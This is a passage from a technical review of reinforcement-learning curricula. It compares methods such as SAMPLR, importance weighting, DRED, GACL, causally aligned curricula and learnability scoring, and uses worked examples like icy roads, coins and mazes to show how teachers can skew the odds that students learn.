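The T-mazes are a harder case. A student that guesses each side equally often, and correctly predicts an average return of 0, has a PVL of 0.5 in a T-maze. In a maze it has never solved, the student predicts 0 and receives 0, so its PVL is 0. SAMPLR's teacher would therefore rank the T-maze above the unsolved maze, the opposite of what the robustness theorem requires. The student would learn the right odds for the T-maze but still not learn to solve mazes.

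The teacher and student influence each other through the coupling that *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* describes. Fictitious transitions correct the teacher's influence on the student by giving outcomes in the student's experience the right probabilities. They also change the information that the teacher gets from the student, but the teacher would still need better scores to judge reliably what the student can still learn.

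The second simulator could help with this too. SAMPLR draws one hidden state per step, but it could draw several, apply the same action in each and average the errors before PVL discards the negative ones. With 16 draws, the coin's expected score would fall from 0.25 to 0.05. The buttons' result depends only on the student's action, so their score would stay at 0.09 and they would now rank above the coin. Drawing more states would multiply the computation needed for simulation, and it wouldn't raise the score of a maze that the student never solves.

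### Reweighting the real outcomes

An older correction needs neither a belief model nor a second simulator. Importance weighting keeps the real outcomes but counts each one in proportion to

weight = (true probability)/(training probability).

If 5% of roads are icy in deployment and 50% in training, an icy road gets a weight of 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and a dry road gets 0.95/0.5 = 1.9. The weighted average for driving fast is 0.5 × 0.1 × (−40) + 0.5 × 1.9 × 10 = 7.5, which is correct.

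*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) used these weights to train on rare events. The method alternates between improving the policy with weighted outcomes and adjusting the training odds to make the policy updates less noisy. This adjustment can automatically identify which rare events the agent needs to practice more.

They tested it on a standard problem in which a weak car has to climb a hill. In 1% of episodes, a rare event shifted the landscape and multiplied all penalties by 1,000. The method learned to produce this event in about 80% of training episodes when the car could see whether it had occurred, and in about 90% when the car couldn't. These shares make sense because the event would account for about 91% of the expected penalty if the episodes were otherwise alike. In both versions, the method did much better than ordinary training, which made almost no progress on the rare events.

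The hidden version resembles the invisible ice problem. The training odds were about 90 times the true odds, but the weights kept the policy optimizing for the true average. Ciosek and Whiteson prove that the method converges to a locally optimal policy under technical conditions, even if the training odds are badly chosen. One condition is that the training odds are never zero, so this method also needs training to cover every case that can occur.

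The weights become unreliable when a level has many hidden factors, because an episode's weight is the product of the weights for each factor. With ten independent stretches of road, each icy 5% of the time in deployment and 50% in training, a few episodes dominate the average. The expected squared weight is 1.81¹⁰, or about 377, so 377 weighted episodes carry roughly as much information as one unweighted episode. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022) shows a similar trade-off in a simulator evaluation of 128 policies, where weights corrected for different choices of action. Weighting whole sequences of actions gave the least biased estimates but also the most variable.

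Weighting each step separately avoids the long product. *FIRE* (2022) does this for a network whose servers occasionally fail. It makes failures more common in training, then multiplies each update by the true probability of that step's outcome divided by its training probability. This suits failures that happen afresh at each step with known odds. Hidden ice that stays the same throughout a level is harder to correct for, because its probability depends on what the student has already seen. The right weight for a step would be the ratio of the posterior under the true odds to the posterior under the teacher's odds, so this approach would still need a belief model.

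Weighting also reduces how much the student learns from each rare event. Each skid on an icy road counts for only 0.1, so together the skids have the same influence as they would at the true odds, but with less noise. In SAMPLR, a skid counts in full, because the student already knows about the ice and the odds need no correction. That is why Jiang and colleagues distinguish their aim, a policy that does well on every level, from maximising expected return.

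### From a card game to belief models

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced fictitious transitions to try to stop cooperating agents from inventing private codes. Its main test was Hanabi, a card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Agents that train together may come to use a hint about colour to mean "play this card". Agents trained with one earlier method averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with partners from the same training run, but 2.52 with partners from other runs.

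Off-Belief Learning trains an agent as though every past action had come from a fixed policy. At the first level, that policy acts at random, so a hint conveys only its literal content. A belief model draws a hand of cards consistent with the literal information, and the agent learns from what would happen next with that hand. These agents scored an average of 20.92 when paired with themselves and 20.85 when paired with agents from other runs.

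Jiang and colleagues treat the teacher as a partner that makes a single move, choosing the level, before the episode begins. The student can learn to treat that choice as a signal. If the teacher usually puts the goal on the left, the student learns to go left whenever it sees a T-maze, which is useless once the teacher is gone. SAMPLR assumes that the teacher drew the level with its true probability, whereas Off-Belief Learning assumes that the partner acted at random.

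Hu and colleagues also considered having the random policy play the first part of each game and the agent play the rest. This would give the past the right odds without fictitious transitions, but random play rarely reaches the situations that a skilled player does. Naive grounding has the same weakness when ice is rare.

The correction has to change the outcomes the agent learns from, because correct beliefs aren't enough if the agent only receives them as an extra input. Hu and colleagues point out that agents would still develop codes and the beliefs would lose their meaning. Similarly, a driver whose display says "5% chance of ice" would learn to ignore the figure if half the roads they drove on were icy.

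SAMPLR's driving experiment tested this under ideal conditions. The belief model used the exact posterior, and the second simulator was a perfect copy of the first. Jiang and colleagues chose this design to keep errors in a learned model from obscuring the effect of the correction. They acknowledge that the method requires known odds for the hidden factors, as naive grounding does, and a simulator that can return to a chosen state. They add that most simulators can do so or be adapted to, and that a program could otherwise learn a model of the environment and estimate the odds from samples.

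No follow-up to SAMPLR in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested such a learned version. The best evidence comes from Hanabi, where the belief model was a neural network that learned to predict the hidden hand one card at a time. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) compares the failure rate of these agents' plays with the exact probability of failure given the literal information. First-level agents fail 1.57 percentage points less often than that probability implies. Fifth-level agents, which train to read more into their partner's actions, fail 21.68 points less often.

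The first-level agents therefore stay close to the literal information on average, as the method intends. However, they fail 13.9 points more often than predicted when they play their newest card without a hint about it, and 3.7 points less often just after a hint about a card's rank. Hanabi is also a favourable case, because the rules give the exact odds and only the player's hand is missing from the simulated state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same shortcut in a related method, where a network needs to predict only the hidden cards and can rebuild the rest of the game from public information. In the driving task, a belief model would likewise need to predict only the ice.

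Physical tasks usually have no exact posterior. For continuous environments, *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses several learned models of how the world behaves. Each model starts with the same probability, which rises or falls according to how well the model predicted each new step. SAMPLR would need the starting probabilities to match the true odds instead.

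A learned belief can also be too confident. *EMPIRIC* (2026), a system for planning robot actions, widens its beliefs because its learned models' errors on the recorded data usually exceed sensor noise. If a belief model put the chance of ice given frost near 100% when it was really 50%, SAMPLR would teach the student that error, just as a skewed curriculum would.

*Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025) trains a network to draw possible hidden states from an agent's history, then gives the agent the average of the draws as an input. SAMPLR would have to use the draws one at a time, because the average of a dry road and an icy road is a half-slippery road, which may not exist and may call for a different way of driving.

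Finally, a learned belief model needs training data drawn at the true odds, because it would learn the teacher's odds from levels the teacher chose. Robust PLR already produces suitable data, because the fresh levels whose experience it discards come from the ground-truth distribution. These levels made up about half of all episodes in the driving experiment, and a belief model could learn from them without extra simulation. But on average only about one in 2,100 of those tracks would have ice on more than 40% of its tiles, so the model would have the least data on the conditions where SAMPLR's students did better than the rest.

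## Keeping generated levels close to the deployment setting

Naive grounding, importance weighting and SAMPLR all need the true probabilities of the hidden factors, but a designer often has only a sample of deployment tasks, such as a few hundred maps of buildings where a robot will work. Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) use such a sample in *DRED* (data-regularised environment design) to limit which levels a teacher can generate.

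A student that trains only on the sample may memorise it. Suppose coloured tiles lead to the goal in every maze, but one training maze also has a shortcut. If the student recognises that maze from its first view, it can take the shortcut and ignore the tiles. It will then fail in a new maze that begins with the same view but has no shortcut.

Generating more levels makes memorising harder, but the new levels may follow rules that don't hold in deployment. A student can master such levels and still fail at its real task. Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this over-generalisation.

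### Memorised levels lose their score

To study memorising, Garcin and colleagues used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. They trained students on 200 levels of each game, then trained a simple classifier to predict which level a student was in from the student's internal representation. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. The classifier was right 49% of the time when the teacher chose all levels equally often, and 35% when the teacher favoured levels with a high L1 value loss (the average size of the student's prediction errors). Students whose teacher favoured high-loss levels also scored 30% higher on new levels.

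The fixed coin helps explain why. Suppose each coin level has its own pattern of scratches on the screen. A student that memorises the patterns can predict every result, so its value loss on those levels falls to 0 and the teacher stops replaying them. On coins it hasn't memorised, the loss stays at 0.5. This score rises with prediction error, so it favours noisy levels but also steers training away from memorised ones.

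Garcin and colleagues connect these results to a theorem about the generalisation gap, which is the average return on the training levels minus the average return on new levels from the same distribution:

gap ≤ √(2D²I/n).

Here n is the number of training levels, returns lie between −D/2 and D/2, and I is the information that the policy carries about the training levels. The paper instead measures how well the student's representation identifies its current level, and the theorem fails for that quantity. For example, a student that has memorised 512 scratched coins earns 1 in training and 0.5 on new coins, a gap of 0.5. Identifying one level out of 512 takes at most ln 512 = 6.2 units of information, so the formula would allow a gap of at most 0.31. The correlation of 0.6 that the paper reports between this information and the gap, across all the games and ways of choosing levels, is better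 evidence than the theorem.

### Blending real levels

DRED starts with a sample of real levels and a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that learn to compress each level into a list of numbers and rebuild it from them. Training then works like this:

1. Take two levels from the sample, blend their lists of numbers, and turn the result into a new level.
2. Let the student attempt the new level without learning from it.
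3. Store the level if the student solved it at least once and its value loss exceeds that of the lowest-scoring generated level in the store.
4. Train the student on levels from the store, which also holds the whole sample.

The last step controls how fast generated levels enter training. Throughout training, about 30% of draws come from the sample, favoring levels the student hasn't tried recently. The teacher chooses the rest by value loss, at first almost entirely from the sample and by the end from the whole store.

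### Moss, lava and a shifted curriculum

Garcin and colleagues built a gridworld to test the trade-off between memorising and drifting. Moss is more common near the goal, and lava, which ends the episode, is more common far from it. The student sees only a few tiles around it, so the best policy is to head for moss and away from lava. The same simulator can also build levels where moss is unrelated to the goal's location, or where it grows far from the goal.

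The sample contained 512 levels. The tests used 2,048 new levels of the same kind, 448 edge cases with much less moss (half of them also with much more lava), and 216 levels with nine times the area. The table gives average scores over five training runs. Its last column shows how far the training levels had shifted from the sample. Garcin and colleagues measured this shift by comparing how often each type of tile appeared at each distance from the goal, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions match.

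| Teacher | Sample levels | New levels | Edge cases | Large levels | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRED | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| DRED with random edits instead of the autoencoder | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| PLR on the sample only | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Even draws from the sample | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0 |
| ACCEL starting from the sample | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
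| Domain randomisation | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| ACCEL | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Robust PLR | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

DRED scored 1.2 times as high as the next best method (excluding DRED's own variant) on new levels, twice as high on edge cases and three times as high on large levels. Students that trained only on the sample did well on it but lost about a quarter of their score on new levels because they had memorised the sample. Students of the unconstrained teachers did equally badly on the sample and on new levels.

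The generalisation gap misses this second failure, because it is close to 0 when a student does badly everywhere. Garcin and colleagues therefore define a second measure:

shift gap = (average return on levels in the proportions the teacher supplies) − (average return on the sample, with equal weights).

The measure was 0.66 for ACCEL and 0.00 for DRED. ACCEL's students had learned to solve the levels ACCEL gave them, but those levels amounted to a different task. For robust PLR, the measure was 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.45, which is too variable to be informative.

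Domain randomisation, robust PLR and ordinary ACCEL never saw the sample, so their low scores mostly reflect how much access to it helps. The version of ACCEL that started from the sample is a fairer comparison for DRED. It differs from the random-edit version of DRED only in giving generated levels full weight from the start, yet it scored 0.49 on new levels, while random-edit DRED scored 0.77. Replacing random edits with the autoencoder raised DRED's score by another 0.05. Most of the benefit therefore came from training mainly on real levels early on, and much less came from the quality of the generator.

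### A regret-seeking teacher for robots

DRED generates levels and then uses a score to select among them. *Grounded Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a teacher to generate high-regret tasks, and *GACL* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from wheeled robots to four-legged ones.

The method first trains an autoencoder on a set of reference tasks from the target setting. The teacher outputs 32 numbers, which the autoencoder turns into a map or a stretch of terrain. The teacher's reward is the student's regret, estimated with an antagonist as in PAIRED. The teacher also receives the previous task and the student's reward on it, so it can adjust the difficulty. With probability ε, the program draws a reference task instead of using the teacher's proposal.

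In the first experiment, a wheeled robot with a laser scanner crossed cluttered maps without hitting anything. In the second, a four-legged robot walked over rough ground under low ceilings. The table gives success rates.

| Method | Wheeled robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| No curriculum | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Curriculum designed by experts | 76.8% | 74.1% |
| CLUTR, an earlier autoencoder-based teacher | 76.7% | 74.7% |
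| GACL without reference tasks in training | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| GACL | 81.9% | 79.2% |

Wang and colleagues report gains of 6.8% and 6.1% over the best earlier methods. These are relative gains over CLUTR, equal to 5.2 and 4.6 percentage points. For the wheeled robot, the experts' curriculum did slightly better than CLUTR, and measured against that curriculum, the relative gain is 6.5% instead of 6.8%. Success rates varied by several points between runs, and the wheeled results come from only three runs per method.

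When Wang and colleagues stopped drawing reference tasks directly but still let the teacher generate tasks through the autoencoder, success fell by 5.5 points for the wheeled robot and 5.1 for the four-legged one. This eliminated the whole advantage over CLUTR. As with DRED, a generator modelled on the target helped little by itself. Training on real tasks without a curriculum wasn't enough either, since the wheeled robot then succeeded only 76.2% of the time.

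The "real" tasks in both experiments came from another program, whose workings the teacher didn't know, so the results are evidence that a teacher can stay close to one simulated distribution while training on another. Wang and colleagues also ran the wheeled robot's policy on a physical robot, which crossed an obstacle course, though not on every attempt. The experiments don't test whether the robot learned the right probabilities for anything hidden, because it could detect the obstacles as it approached them.

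### A perfect generator and a skewed curriculum

In the moss experiment, PLR replayed only real levels, yet its shift was 0.29, the same as for the version of ACCEL that started from the sample and edited levels freely. Choosing which levels to replay can therefore change the training distribution as much as creating new ones.

The icy road shows how this can happen even when the generator matches deployment exactly. Suppose 5% of the generated roads are icy and the ice stays part of each stored level. As before, a student that drives fast earns 10 on a dry road and −40 on an icy one, so it expects 7.5 if it predicts its average return correctly. Its L1 value loss is 2.5 on a dry road and 47.5 on an icy one. If the teacher replays roads in proportion to this score, then

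icy share of training = (0.05 × 47.5)/(0.05 × 47.5 + 0.95 × 2.5) = 0.5.

Ice makes up half of the training levels, ten times its share of the generator's output, so the student learns to drive slowly, which is the wrong policy for deployment. The share is exactly half because, when a value prediction is right on average, its overestimates and underestimates have the same total size. Replaying levels in proportion to L1 value loss therefore gives any two outcomes equal shares, however rare one of them is.

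The skew toward icy roads doesn't last. A student that always drives slowly earns 5 on every road and predicts 5, so every score falls to 0 and the teacher no longer favors ice. Once icy roads return to their true share, driving fast is again the better choice and the cycle can restart. The teacher in the fruit experiment produced similar swings. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* notes that these swings add to the changes every student causes by visiting different parts of a level as it learns.

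PVL skews the odds in the opposite direction. It is 2.5 for the fast driver on a dry road and 0 on an icy one, so replaying levels in proportion to PVL would drop the icy roads. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses this replay rule in PATH, a method that moves from easier levels to harder ones along a graph of prerequisites. PATH aims to master every level within reach, so the designer doesn't need to know how common each level is. Ignoring how common levels are is reasonable for mazes the student can learn to tell apart, but it doesn't prevent wrong odds for ice the student can't see.

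Mixing in real roads at random reduces the skew. If a share ε of training consists of such roads and the rest follows the L1 score, the icy share is 0.05ε + 0.5(1 − ε). With ε at 0.3, as in DRED, this is 36.5%. Driving fast remains the better policy only if the icy share is below 10%, which requires ε to be above 0.89 and leaves the teacher in control of less than 11% of training. DRED ranks levels instead of weighting them by their scores, so its exact shares would differ, but nothing in its design keeps them near the true odds.

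The skew in the moss experiment did little harm. PLR's shift gap was −0.07, which is within the variation between runs. Moss grows near the goal in all the real levels, so it still indicates that the goal is nearby whichever of them the teacher replays. Training on a sample of real levels preserves relationships that hold within each level, such as the one between moss and the goal, but the teacher's choice of replays can still skew frequencies across levels, such as the share of roads with ice, unless the simulator redraws the ice on every replay.

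### Edits that leave the best decision alone

A designer who doesn't know the odds and has no sample may still know how the task works. In *Causally Aligned Curriculum Learning*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) use this kind of knowledge to determine which features a teacher can safely change. They focus mainly on unobserved confounders, which are hidden factors that affect both something the student sees and something else, such as its reward.

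Their example is a version of Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. At each step, a hidden bit makes the box yellow a quarter of the time and blue the rest. Pushing the box into the goal gives a reward of 10 if the bit is set to yellow and −10 if it is set to blue. Every other step gives a reward of −0.1. The student sees the colour, so the best policy is to bring the box next to the goal, wait until it turns yellow and push it in.

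Now suppose a teacher tries to simplify the task by painting the box yellow for good. The hidden bit still sets the reward, so a push earns

0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−10) = −5

on average. The student learns never to push a yellow box, which is exactly wrong for the original game.

This differs from CICS because the probability of the hidden bit never changed. Instead, the teacher broke the link between the clue and the bit. Naive grounding, which draws the bit at its true rate, wouldn't repair that link.

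The safety condition uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Add a marker E to the diagram, with an arrow into every variable the teacher edits. The edit is safe for an action X if

E is independent of the rewards that X can affect, given X and what the student observes when choosing X.

In the diagram, this means the action and observation together block every path from E to those rewards. Li and colleagues prove that the best decision is then the same in the edited and original tasks for every observation that can arise in both tasks under their best policies.

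Moving the box's starting position passes this test because, once the student sees where the box is, how it got there doesn't affect later rewards. Painting the box fails because what the student can infer from a yellow box depends on whether the hidden bit or the teacher set the colour. If the student observes everything that directly affects its reward, the teacher can edit any feature of the state, which is consistent with the finding that visible walls are harmless.

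The condition is sufficient, so it may rule out some harmless edits. It also doesn't ensure that a sequence of safe tasks produces a good student, since practice on one task can undo what the student learned on another. In a two-step example, a student's expected return in the target task falls from 0.55 to 0.5 after it trains on a second safe task. Li and colleagues avoid this by working backwards from the last action. The first tasks allow only edits that are safe for that action, the next only edits that are safe for the last two actions, and so on, so the set of protected decisions never shrinks.

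Li and colleagues tested the idea with four existing curriculum methods, including PLR, on coloured Sokoban and two versions of a button maze. In the mazes, the goal's colour flashes at random until the student presses a button, and stepping on the goal too early usually brings a penalty. When the methods could change the starting positions and fix the colours, none of them produced a student that learned the target task. When Li and colleagues removed the unsafe edits and changed nothing else, students trained with each of the four methods reached the best policy and beat students trained directly on the target.

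The experiments show that ordinary curriculum methods fail to avoid unsafe tasks in games designed to contain them. Unsafe tasks made up 66% to 69% of the curricula in Sokoban and 87% to 90% in the first button maze. These shares don't show that the methods sought out unsafe tasks. In Sokoban, a teacher that chose at random between leaving the box alone, painting it yellow and painting it blue would also make two-thirds of tasks unsafe.

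In the fruit task, the teacher could edit the rooms under the same condition, but not which fruit is correct. Naive grounding divides control the same way, but here the division follows from the diagram alone, without any probabilities. It also has the same drawback, because the student gets no extra practice on rare hidden dangers.

### What each correction has to know

| Method | What the designer must supply | What the method secures |
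|---|---|---|
| ReMiDi | Nothing about deployment, but a way to tell which levels look alike | A minimax regret policy that improves on levels outside the worst group, if each round reaches equilibrium |
| Naive grounding | The hidden factors and their true odds | The right odds for those factors |
| Importance weighting | The true odds and the training odds | The right average, with a lot of noise when there are many hidden factors |
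| SAMPLR | The true odds, a belief model and a second simulator | The best decision after every history that occurs in training, once value estimates are accurate |
| DRED | A sample of deployment levels | No formal guarantee; a small shift in one gridworld |
| GACL | A sample of deployment tasks | At least a share ε of training on real tasks |
| Causally aligned curricula | A causal diagram and a simulator of the target task | The same best decisions in the edited tasks and the target |

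GACL's guarantee protects better against missing levels than against levels that appear with the wrong frequency. Every reference task keeps at least a fraction ε of its proper frequency, so a regret-maximising teacher can't remove ordinary mazes from training altogether, as it does in regret stagnation. But the total variation distance between the training and reference task distributions can be as large as 1 − ε, which is enough to change the best action on an icy road.

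Methods that learn from a sample also depend on its size and on what it records. If 5% of roads are icy, a sample of 512 roads will contain about 26 icy ones, and the estimated rate will usually be within two percentage points of the truth. A sample of 20 roads has a 36% chance of containing no icy ones, and an autoencoder trained on such a sample probably won't generate any. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that collecting enough real tasks may be hard where examples are scarce. Even a large sample doesn't help if it doesn't record the hidden factor. Maps of obstacles, like those in the wheeled-robot experiment, show where the walls are but not where the floor is slippery.

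A designer can draw a causal diagram without knowing any frequencies, but the diagram has to be correct. If the designer of the Sokoban game left out the arrow from the hidden bit to the reward, painting the box would pass the test. Li and colleagues list inaccurate diagrams as a limitation and suggest learning the diagram from data.

These methods have different enough weaknesses that a designer could combine them. A diagram could identify the factors that the teacher mustn't control, and a sample that records those factors could supply their probabilities. The simulator could then redraw the factors on every replay while the teacher chose everything else. None of these studies tried this combination, and it wouldn't stop luck from inflating the teacher's scores.

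## Whether any score can tell a noisy level from a learnable one

Because regret estimates are unreliable, some researchers instead train the student on levels it solves some of the time.

### Levels the student sometimes solves

Rutherford and colleagues criticised the usual regret scores in JaxNav and proposed another method, Sampling for Learnability. It ranks levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate. They interpret p as the chance that an attempt gives the student a success to learn from, and 1 − p as the room left for improvement. Learnability is 0 for a level the student always or never solves, and peaks at 0.25 for a level the student solves half the time.

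*Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) derives the formula for some simple learning problems. For example, suppose the student in the two-button level presses the rewarding button with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a number that training adjusts. A small training step raises z in proportion to p(1 − p), which raises p in proportion to [p(1 − p)]². A student that is right half the time therefore improves nearly eight times as fast as one that is right 90% of the time.

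In JaxNav, the teacher runs the student on 5,000 random levels for 2,000 steps each, without training, and stores the 100 levels with the highest learnability. The student trains on those for 50 updates before the teacher starts again with new levels. The stored levels had an average learnability of 0.22. The levels stored by PLR and ACCEL averaged only 0.01 to 0.02, hardly better than random levels, which averaged 0.01.

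Sampling for Learnability also did well outside the single-robot task. With four robots on the map, it beat both domain randomisation and the regret-based teachers, which did no better than domain randomisation. In XLand-Minigrid it beat PLR and domain randomisation using about as much computing time as PLR. In ordinary mazes most methods did equally well on hand-designed tests, but students trained on learnable levels did better than the others when each was scored on its own worst levels. That advantage disappeared in mazes with half as many walls. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* cites these results as its reason for selecting levels by learnability.

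### The same returns from luck and from inexperience

The tossed coin has a success rate of 0.5 whatever the student does, so its learnability stays at 0.25, the highest possible, throughout training. If 2% of the random levels in JaxNav were coins, the 100 or so in each batch would fill most of the store.

The derivation fails here because it assumes that training can change p, and nothing the student learns affects its chance of winning the toss. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a milder case where a checker sometimes marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right. If both errors are equally common, a success rate of one half still gives the fastest learning, but learning slows to a halt as the error rate nears 50%.

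No other formula based on the student's current returns would tell the two levels apart any better. Suppose the student attempts a level n times without learning in between, and the score is any function of the n returns. On the coin level, each return is independently 1 or 0 with equal probability. The same is true on the button level if the student presses the buttons at random. Every sequence of n returns therefore has probability 2^(−n) on both levels, so the score has the same distribution on both.

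A test built on such a score can't beat guessing. If it flags 80% of the coin levels as noise, it also flags 80% of the button levels, which the student could still learn. More attempts don't help, because they only give a more precise estimate of a distribution that the two levels share.

The argument also applies when returns aren't just wins and losses. For any deterministic level, one can build a second level that ignores the student's actions and gives a return drawn at random from those the student currently gets on the first. The two levels produce the same distribution of returns until the student improves on the first.

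Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic environments with two outcomes, where it makes sense to choose levels on which the student's results are inconsistent. If a level has no randomness of its own, the student's returns vary only because its choices vary, so it could do better by always repeating its best attempt.

### Measuring the spread of returns

For environments with more than two outcomes, Rutherford and colleagues suggest replacing p(1 − p) with the variance of the student's returns. The two are equal when returns are 1 or 0. Korshunova, Jiang and colleagues had already tried a similar score in *Return Dispersion as an Estimator of Learning Potential for Prioritized Level Replay* (2021). They ran each level 12 extra times and used either the standard deviation of the returns or the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

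Scoring a level by the spread of the student's returns is meant to avoid a fault in value loss. Suppose the goal is out of sight at one end of a corridor and the student always checks the left end first. Until the student finds out which end has the goal, its value function makes the same predictions for both possible levels. Those predictions are wrong on both, so value loss is above 0. But on each level, the student gets the same return every time, so the spread is 0.

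Korshunova and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't help when the rewards themselves are random. They also show that the two kinds of score are closely related, since the squared prediction error over a whole episode is a single-sample estimate of the variance of returns. The coin's returns have a standard deviation of 0.5, again the highest possible for a level that gives a reward of 1 or 0.

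Dividing the standard deviation by the mean makes the score more misleading when wins are rare and due to luck. A lottery ticket that wins 1% of the time has an 11% chance of winning at least once in 12 attempts. A single win in those 12 gives a coefficient of variation of 3.3, compared with about 1 for the coin. If the teacher tried 1,000 such tickets, more than 100 would rank above almost every coin and every level that the student solves half the time.

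The experiments used Procgen, whose games have no random transitions. In the six games that give a single reward for finishing, at least one of the two measures matched or beat the L1 value loss, but across all 16 games neither improved on it. In one game, the student could collect extra rewards by destroying objects on the way to the goal, which made the spread in its returns a poor measure of its skill. Korshunova and colleagues call the method impractical because the 12 extra attempts per level produced no training data.

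Monette and colleagues extended learnability to what they call general deterministic settings. They found that levels on which the student does very badly can also have widely spread returns, so they give less weight to levels whose average is unusual:

score = (standard deviation of returns on the level) × (height, at the level's average return, of a bell curve fitted to the averages of all stored levels).

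Students trained with this score did better than those trained by PLR with MaxMC in Craftax, a complex survival game. The method also made its largest gains in XLand-Minigrid, but only when it used learnability. Its convergence proof doesn't cover these scores, because a student that maximises its return isn't playing directly against a teacher that maximises spread.

The bell curve would make the trouble with coins worse, because the more coins the store holds, the harder it becomes for anything else to enter. Suppose half the store is coins and half is levels that the student solves 90% of the time. The two averages, 0.5 and 0.9, are equally far from the overall mean, so the coins score 1.7 times as high because of their larger spread. If coins make up 90% of the store, the curve narrows around 0.5 and they score about 140 times as high.

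### When the luck is a hidden fact

Learnability handles the fixed coin better than regret does. A student that guesses heads with probability q succeeds with probability q on the heads level and 1 − q on the tails level. Both levels therefore have a learnability of q(1 − q), so the teacher doesn't change their relative odds from those set by the generator.

If tails comes up nine times in ten, the student learns to guess tails every time. It then always wins on the tails level and always loses on the heads level, so both scores fall to 0 and the teacher moves on to other levels. A regret-maximising teacher would instead return to the heads level, where the student's regret is now 1. If heads and tails are equally likely, the student has no incentive to favour either guess, and both levels keep the top score as long as it guesses evenly.

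A teacher that scores levels by learnability should have little trouble with the lever game of Beukman and colleagues, where a teacher with exact regret failed. When the answer is hidden, the student is right once in 64 attempts, which gives a learnability of 0.015. Levels with a visible answer score higher as long as the student's success rate on them is between 1/64 and 63/64, so the teacher would keep choosing those levels until the student had almost mastered them.

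A score based on the spread of returns would not have this advantage, because spread grows with the size of the rewards. Levels with hidden answers return 10 or −10, so their standard deviation is 2.5 even though the student nearly always loses. Levels with visible answers return 1 or −1, so their standard deviation never exceeds 1. The score would therefore rank the hidden-answer levels higher, and the bell curve wouldn't reverse this ranking in a store split evenly between the two kinds of level.

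### What the student's updates reveal

The proof applies to scores that use only returns, but a teacher could also look at how each attempt changes the student. For example, suppose a student presses each button half the time and correctly predicts a return of 0.5. A standard policy update multiplies the difference between the return and the prediction by the direction in z that makes the chosen action more likely. This gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 after a press of the rewarding button and (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 after a press of the other, so every attempt pushes z the same way.

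Let z control the guess of heads on the coin. Guessing heads and winning, or guessing tails and losing, gives an update of 0.25, while the other two outcomes give −0.25. Each update is as large as on the buttons, but the positive and negative ones tend to cancel. Averaged over 16 attempts, the update is 0.25 on the buttons and typically within about 0.06 of zero on the coin. In long episodes and large networks, many actions and parameters contribute to each update, so a teacher would need far more attempts to detect the difference.

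This test fails on the fixed coin when the teacher evaluates each level separately. Every update is 0.25 on the heads level, as on the buttons, and −0.25 on the tails level. The conflict appears only when the teacher evaluates the two levels together, just as irreducible regret exists only for a mix of levels.

### A second agent or a second test

Comparing the student's average return with another agent's, as PAIRED could do, also shows that the level's outcome depends on a coin flip, but it requires training a second agent and running many more attempts.

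This comparison fails when the agents have the same gap in their knowledge. Suppose a sign at the start of a T-maze shows where the goal is, and neither agent has learned to read it. Both win half the time, so the comparison can't distinguish this learnable maze from a level where they guess a coin flip. Different habits cause the opposite error, where a noisy level looks learnable. If the second agent always guesses heads and the student always guesses tails, the heads level shows a difference of 1, although neither agent knows anything about the coin. Telling the second agent the hidden face wouldn't help, because it would bring back irreducible regret.

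A teacher can test the same student before and after practice, without a second agent. The student's success rate rises on the buttons and stays at 50% on the coin, but small gains take many attempts to detect. With n attempts before practice and n after, the measured change has a standard deviation of about √(0.5/n). To detect a rise from 50% to 60% at two standard deviations, the teacher needs n = 200. A rise from 50% to 51% requires n = 20,000. The student may also show no progress on a hard maze until it first reaches the goal.

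Progress on one level can be misleading too. If the teacher replays only the heads level of the fixed coin, the student's success rate rises from 50% to 100% on that level and falls to 0% on the tails level. The teacher has to test both levels to find that the student has learned nothing useful.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use progress in prediction to guide an agent's exploration within an environment. The title refers to the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for surprise keeps watching a television showing static. They train one network to predict the next observation and another to predict how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The agent's reward is this estimate of the old error minus the new error, so watching static is no longer rewarded once the predictions stop improving.

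They tested this in a hill-climbing task with an extra control that froze the car and showed random readings. Adding that control reduced the share of possible position and speed combinations their agent visited from 76.5% to 67.0%, a relative drop of 12.4%. The share for an agent that sought disagreement between several models fell from 91.2% to 61.0%, a relative drop of 33.1%. With only five runs per method, the difference between 67.0% and 61.0% could be due to chance, but the noise clearly reduced the disagreement-seeking agent's coverage more.

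### Disagreement between models

Disagreement between models can separate noise from what the models haven't yet learned, because they can all learn the same odds for an event that none of them can predict. For example, every model learns to predict 0.5 for the pixel that shows how the coin landed. On an unfamiliar kind of level, models that started from different random weights will tend to make different predictions.

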